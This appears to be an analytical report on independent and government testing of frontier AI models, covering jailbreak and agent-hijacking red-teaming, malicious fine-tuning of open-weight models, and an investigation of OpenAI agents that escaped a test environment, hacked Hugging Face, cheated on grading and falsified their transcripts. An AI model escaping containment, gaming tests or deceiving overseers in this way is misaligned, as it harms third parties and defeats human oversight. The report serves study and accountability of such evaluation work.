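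Yet the o3 test also supports the evaluators' argument about laws. A law passed in early 2025 might well have required a few weeks of testing and left out access to the model's reasoning. METR's experience showed why that access matters, and OpenAI provided it for GPT-5. The agreements that let METR and Apollo staff work inside developers in late 2026 go further. Critics can rightly reply that better access does not give an evaluator any power over the release.

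Developers could address false reassurance without waiting for a law. Whenever they cite an outside test, they should say which checkpoint the evaluator tested. If they have since fixed the problems the evaluator found, they should ask it to run the same tests on the version they intend to release. For Claude Opus 4, Apollo had already built the tests, so a second run would probably have taken much less time than the first.

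## Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

Apollo did not test the repaired Claude Opus 4 before its release. Over several months of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers attack their safeguards repeatedly, and fixed weaknesses as the testers reported them. The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies described the work on September 12.

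### What a government tester brings

Britain launched its institute in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States founded its own that year within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the American name change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The renamed US centre kept testing models for much the same dangers, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

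Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

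A government tester doesn't depend on a developer's fees, so it has no future contract to lose, but its public funding can still be small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Government testers can also use classified knowledge. Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency on a classifier that flags conversations seeking help with nuclear weapons, and now runs it on Claude's traffic. A private tester without a security clearance could not check such a classifier against real weapons secrets. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed the findings it described in September 2025 to classified information. Both put more weight on the testers' mix of skills and level of access.

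### Two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer for its user, sometimes on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is the main account of CAISI's tests. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later red-teamed the released product.

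The team found two new security weaknesses, with help from ChatGPT Agent itself. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further work, the team combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time.

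A 50% success rate is high for an attack like this. An attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once.

CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Even a fix that fast limits harm only from the day of the report. OpenAI did not say how long the weaknesses had existed, whether anyone else had used them, or whether CAISI had tested the fix.

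A team with only a few days might have stopped at CAISI's first conclusion and reported two harmless bugs. The mix of skills probably mattered too, because a conventional security specialist could easily have dismissed the flaws and a language model specialist might not have looked for them.

### The biological safeguards

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests.

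OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, which helped them find weak points faster. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

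Real attackers would not have this extra access, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find, so not every finding should be read as an immediate danger. But a small team of testers has only a few months, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. The extra access partly makes up for that difference.

AISI made more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration after AISI found ways for harmful material to pass without triggering moderation. In other cases it corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring system on a set of AISI's jailbreaks and improved it. AISI then tested again. The two teams met about once a week, but OpenAI gave no dates for individual fixes, so it's unclear whether the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent was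 typical.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. An ordinary user who tried to develop one would probably have lost their account before succeeding. That protection depends on OpenAI acting on the alarms, and an attacker with a supply of new accounts could weaken it.

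The institutes published very little about these tests. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that AISI had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same two weeks later. Taxpayers had funded the testers but learned of their findings from the companies being tested, including AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's progress, which OpenAI reported.

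### What repeated access added

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its constitutional classifiers, programs that screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get around its safeguards. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it as they faced stronger defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores, along with documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

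Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of only blocking that method. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into an effective one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account. Anthropic did not say how many problems the testers reported or how long the fixes took.

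A single test might have found the jailbreak that prompted the redesign, but it could not have shown whether the redesign worked or introduced new weaknesses. Both companies concluded that sustained work uncovers more than one-off tests. That is very plausible, but neither company compared the two under equal conditions. The government teams also had far deeper access than most evaluators get, which may explain some of their success.

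Testers who spend months testing a safeguard and helping to improve it are partly judging their own work when they evaluate it again. Rules for financial auditors restrict this kind of self-review for the same reason. AISI's stated purpose is both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A second team that had taken no part in the improvements could do the final evaluation, though it would need some time to learn the system.

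### Agreements and publications in 2026

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

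AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Microsoft announced a testing agreement with AISI in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

On December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken through a simulated company network the first time AISI used it. Its staff had spent five months building the network to test hacking ability. The institute told readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours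 and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. The test therefore measured what the models can do, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold against a real attacker. The public learned of the result two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

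The AI Security Institute also found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, people could download models with abilities like these in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to them.

The American centre became less open over the same period. By August it had stopped publishing reports on particular models, and Congress was asking why, according to ABC News. It still issues general guidance. In October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards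 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Who can demand a model, or hold one back

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A separate clause rules out any mandatory licence or advance clearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The White House Accord, which developers signed in September, is also voluntary.

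The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's voluntary arrangements. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this has happened. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Decoder reported in June that OpenAI had asked for stronger rules, including mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI for the most powerful models.

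Governments can also restrict a model through export controls. In June, the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

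Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That is a reasonable aim when a model may be able to break into government networks, but the request left AISI's access dependent on a foreign government as well as on the companies. The United States reversed its position after 17 days. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but he acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology".

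### Independence from the state

A tester that takes no money from developers may still answer to a government that wants those developers to succeed. The American government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race and adds, "We intend to win it." CAISI's official tasks include protecting American developers from security threats and serving as the industry's main contact in government. Helping OpenAI repair ChatGPT Agent served the company, its users and the government, but their interests would conflict if CAISI found an American model too dangerous to sell.

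Political control over the centre has also grown. The government removed Collin Burns as director after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for suppressed findings.

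The June order put the NSA in charge of secret tests used to decide which models the government counts as frontier models. This creates a further conflict, because an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a software weakness for its own use, while the developer's customers need it repaired. CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws at once, but users would be safer if a published rule required such prompt reporting every time.

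Britain has no major developer to protect, which gives AISI more freedom to criticise. But the British government still wants the industry's investment, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has spoken of finding a "sweet spot" between innovation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also set requirements for government contracts and help British testing firms grow. This could produce more evaluators, which the field badly needs, but it would give AISI a stake in firms whose work it should judge impartially.

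AISI's December publication is good evidence that it doesn't soften its results to please OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers. Burnham had already seen the findings when he declared a "tipping point" in AI the day before their publication, and they supported his call for a global agreement. How AISI handles a result that embarrasses its own government will be a better test.

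Both countries could reduce these risks by giving their institute's director a fixed term and requiring the institute to publish a short account of every evaluation within a set time. The account would state the version tested, the result and the developer's response, and omit anything that would help an attacker. Keeping methods secret is a good reason to shorten an account but not to withhold it, since AISI reported its December result without explaining how the models broke in.

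## METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, and its review of an Anthropic risk report

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a business day because it controlled the product. It gave up that control with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released on August 5, 2025, as open-weight models that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and train further. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

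Before the release, OpenAI asked outsiders to check its estimate of the harm such attackers could do. METR made 17 recommendations and later published a tally of those OpenAI had followed.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI estimated the worst case by carrying out the attack itself, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who has machine learning skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

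They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, scored lower on the other three, and did no better than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

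OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was only slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. It had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

The experiment shows only what OpenAI could get out of the model in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were basic. People will still have the weights when better data and tools exist.

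### What METR saw and could recommend

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. They reviewed the methodology of the experiments but did not repeat them. METR says the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned in this way. They also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after this review, so the advice could still affect them.

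OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to improve how OpenAI drew out the model's dangerous abilities or add tests. It also had to concern catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. These limits kept the advice practical but excluded slower work, such as a laboratory trial of whether the model helps real novices. They also make the adoption rate look better, because OpenAI ruled out the most demanding requests in advance.

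Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA underestimated a model's ability, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that the model was below High.

METR asked for more checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. It fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA and reran all the models. It also added a test based on procedures that experts had used but that were not available online. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than the experts at finding errors. Following METR's advice therefore left OpenAI's conclusion unchanged but better supported.

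### Eight recommendations or nine

METR sorted its recommendations by type and marked six of them as urgent:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR reports that OpenAI put the total at nine. The difference probably comes from the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to set clear criteria for rating a model High. METR counted it as only partly addressed, while OpenAI's model card lists it as implemented.

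OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones but only three of the other 11. If METR chose the urgent ones well, that is a much better result than the total suggests. OpenAI was also more willing to push the model harder on existing tests than to add new ones, perhaps because the schedule was too short to build good tests.

According to OpenAI's summary, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them urgent, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. These totals don't fit with METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because the other two reviewers would then have made five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, but a numbered list showing who made each one would have explained the discrepancy.

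OpenAI does explain in the model card why it rejected three urgent recommendations, none of them among METR's urgent six. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. That was reasonable, and it shows why a developer should not aim to adopt every recommendation.

A count of recommendations also gives a clarifying sentence in a paper the same weight as a new training dataset, and it can't show what OpenAI would have done without the advice. Even so, the count is far more informative than OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which connected no particular policy to a tester's finding. For gpt-oss, readers can trace METR's request for better biology data to the dataset OpenAI built and the resulting score.

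### The undisclosed thresholds

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria on which results would lead it to rate a model High, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that takes into account test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk.

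Pre-registration means setting a standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the answer they want. It reassures outsiders only if they can check what the standard was and when the company set it. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot check the rating even if they accept every test score. For example, if a model reached High by beating the experts on three of the four biology tests, o3 had already reached it. If the rule required all four, o3 fell short only on ProtocolQA.

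OpenAI has a fair argument for using judgement, because a faulty test can produce a misleading score. But it could publish its thresholds and explain any decision to depart from them. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers regularly update their thresholds and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

### What OpenAI removed, and what it did not ask

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. It says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it made one material edit. In discussing the criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference.

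Companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, but comparing a draft with the final version is one of the best ways to see what a review changed. This comparison concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. METR at least disclosed the edit, so readers know something is missing and roughly what it was about.

METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked it whether the justification for the thresholds was clear, not whether it was right. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers or well-meaning developers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the new weights.

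METR's 17 recommendations therefore improved the evidence for OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI did not ask METR's opinion of the decision itself. This matters more for open weights than for a product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if the decision was wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026, Anthropic let METR judge both a conclusion and the method behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Very fast progress, especially in AI research, could upset the balance of power between countries or give a model with dangerous goals the means to do enormous damage. Anthropic rated this risk "very low".

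Anthropic's usual tests could no longer support that rating on their own. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic used to rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. The company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

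According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI progress was speeding up. In correspondence, Anthropic also gave examples of the model's mistakes. METR drew on its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. For that review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

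METR's most telling criticism came from survey questions the public had not seen. The lowest answer a participant could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anyone who put the chance below 50%, whether at 40% or 0.1%, had to choose it, so even a unanimous result could not support a rating of "very low". METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right, because surveying 1,600 people with the same answer options would not have fixed this problem.

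Five of the 16 participants had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on worrying answers, it had no similar way to find a participant who had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely".

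METR also doubted that staff could judge the model's effect on their work accurately, because its own research on software developers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It had two objections to the wider argument:

- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that AI would automate it first.
- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster.

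METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

This criticism is more serious than METR's agreement suggests. Nobody had months of public experience with Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it in February, and developers will not have such experience when they release their next models either. Anthropic reached a conclusion that METR considers right, but its evidence might not have revealed the mistake if the conclusion had been wrong.

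### Two versions of one review

METR began the review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. On April 27, it gave the company two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated version assumed corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and recommended that readers use the original.

The main correction concerned one of the five participants Anthropic had contacted again. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, although they never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The other correction was to describe the improvements participants were asked to imagine as "modest," as the survey had.

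The two corrections resolved two of the nine issues in METR's original review and raised METR's rating of how clearly Anthropic had presented its evidence from "significant issue" to "sufficient". The remaining issues were about the strength of the reasoning, and small wording changes could not fix most of them. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%.

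Publishing both versions was the right choice. From the updated review alone, readers would have learned that Anthropic had presented its evidence well, but the original mistake would not have been prominent. The assessment would also have been of a corrected report that METR was still expecting.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and could veto its publication, but did neither. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, which made a quiet veto harder because people would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

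In August, Anthropic corrected its February report, which had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic had run the models there without their bioweapon filters. It now says the risk in February was low rather than very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR had stated in its review that it did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

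## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, METR investigated harm that models had already done, after earlier reviewing potential harm in its work on gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk report. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

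OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the models had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. They published their findings on August 26.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, about two weeks after Hugging Face locked the models out. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but went back twice in August, for six days in total, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

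The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent, a model working through a long task on its own. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, but the investigators still did not know how much was missing. On the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent each other and tried to trace each one to the agent that sent it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

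OpenAI then supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated their coverage of the agents' activity at slightly over 90%. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

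The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

### What they concluded

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

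The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from one conclusion to the next:

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Strong, because the final records were nearly complete |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Strong in the transcripts examined, but the scans covered only 10 to 30 of them |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was graded, so that they could cheat | Moderate: an AI system found this motive in 97 of 100 agents, but nobody checked its work carefully |
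| About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions | Good for the small, obvious trials found, but subtler cases may have escaped notice |
| Agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people | Weak, because the scans could have missed serious cases |

The investigators' scans found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on. None of them tried to.

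Cotra later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators warned in their report that their AI tools may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which is a reason for caution about her interpretation.

### What the investigators could not examine

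A day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for inquiries of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI provided the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

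The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but not test what they would have done in other circumstances. For instance, they could not give the same model a solvable task to see whether it still cheated.

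The investigators had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. By the time OpenAI copied the message records on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

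The tools also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk described the analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

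GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using it was still better than relying on manual review, which could not have covered this much material in the time available. A model from another developer might have provided a useful second check, though OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

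OpenAI also decided which part of the incident the investigators would examine. The agreement contained seven questions about the agents' behaviour and covered June 26 to July 13. Almost everything the investigators read dated from the last week of that period. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after July 13. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI said it had slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring, but METR gave no opinion in its report on whether those steps were enough.

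### Who paid and who controlled publication

As usual, METR took no payment from the developer except free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000 in this case. OpenAI therefore supplied the records, the main tool for reading them and the computing power to run that tool.

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The public version of the report could include at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. They marked significant redactions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

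OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had been aware of a risk that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions.

That disclosure is unusually candid and describes a pressure that a list of redactions would not show. The pressure probably affected the tone more than the counts of agents and messages. If a company were required to admit a team, the team would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

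OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day. It covered the whole two-month episode in less depth, according to The Indian Express. METR's team had not seen it beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims, so readers cannot treat the two reports as confirming each other.

### The dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

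Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said nobody had told him what he had done wrong or given him anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

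Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, and denied it.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described publicly. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI had also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing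 information with an outside organisation.

Both accounts involve contact with outside evaluators, and the dispute is about whether the researchers broke a rule. Outsiders cannot settle it without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company cannot let each employee decide which secrets to share. But Korbak's work required him to discuss confidential material with METR, so it matters a great deal whether anyone had given him written limits.

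On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and to protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four organisations in the agreements the company announced in November.

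### Why investigators need staff who can talk

Outside investigators can only ask for records they know exist. At OpenAI, the investigators relied on staff to explain how the company had selected the transcripts. Several researchers also told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. The investigators couldn't confirm this without access to the training, but later investigators would know to ask for it.

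The dismissals came too late to affect those conversations, but they could easily affect later ones. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague was dismissed has good reason to say less than the rules allow, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree in advance on access rights, rules for handling information and legal protections. For an incident investigation, the terms should also include written guidance for each employee on what they may share and whom to ask when unsure. This would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

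### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's own agreement with METR includes a version of this protection, permitting employees to share confidential information. METR is investigating four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

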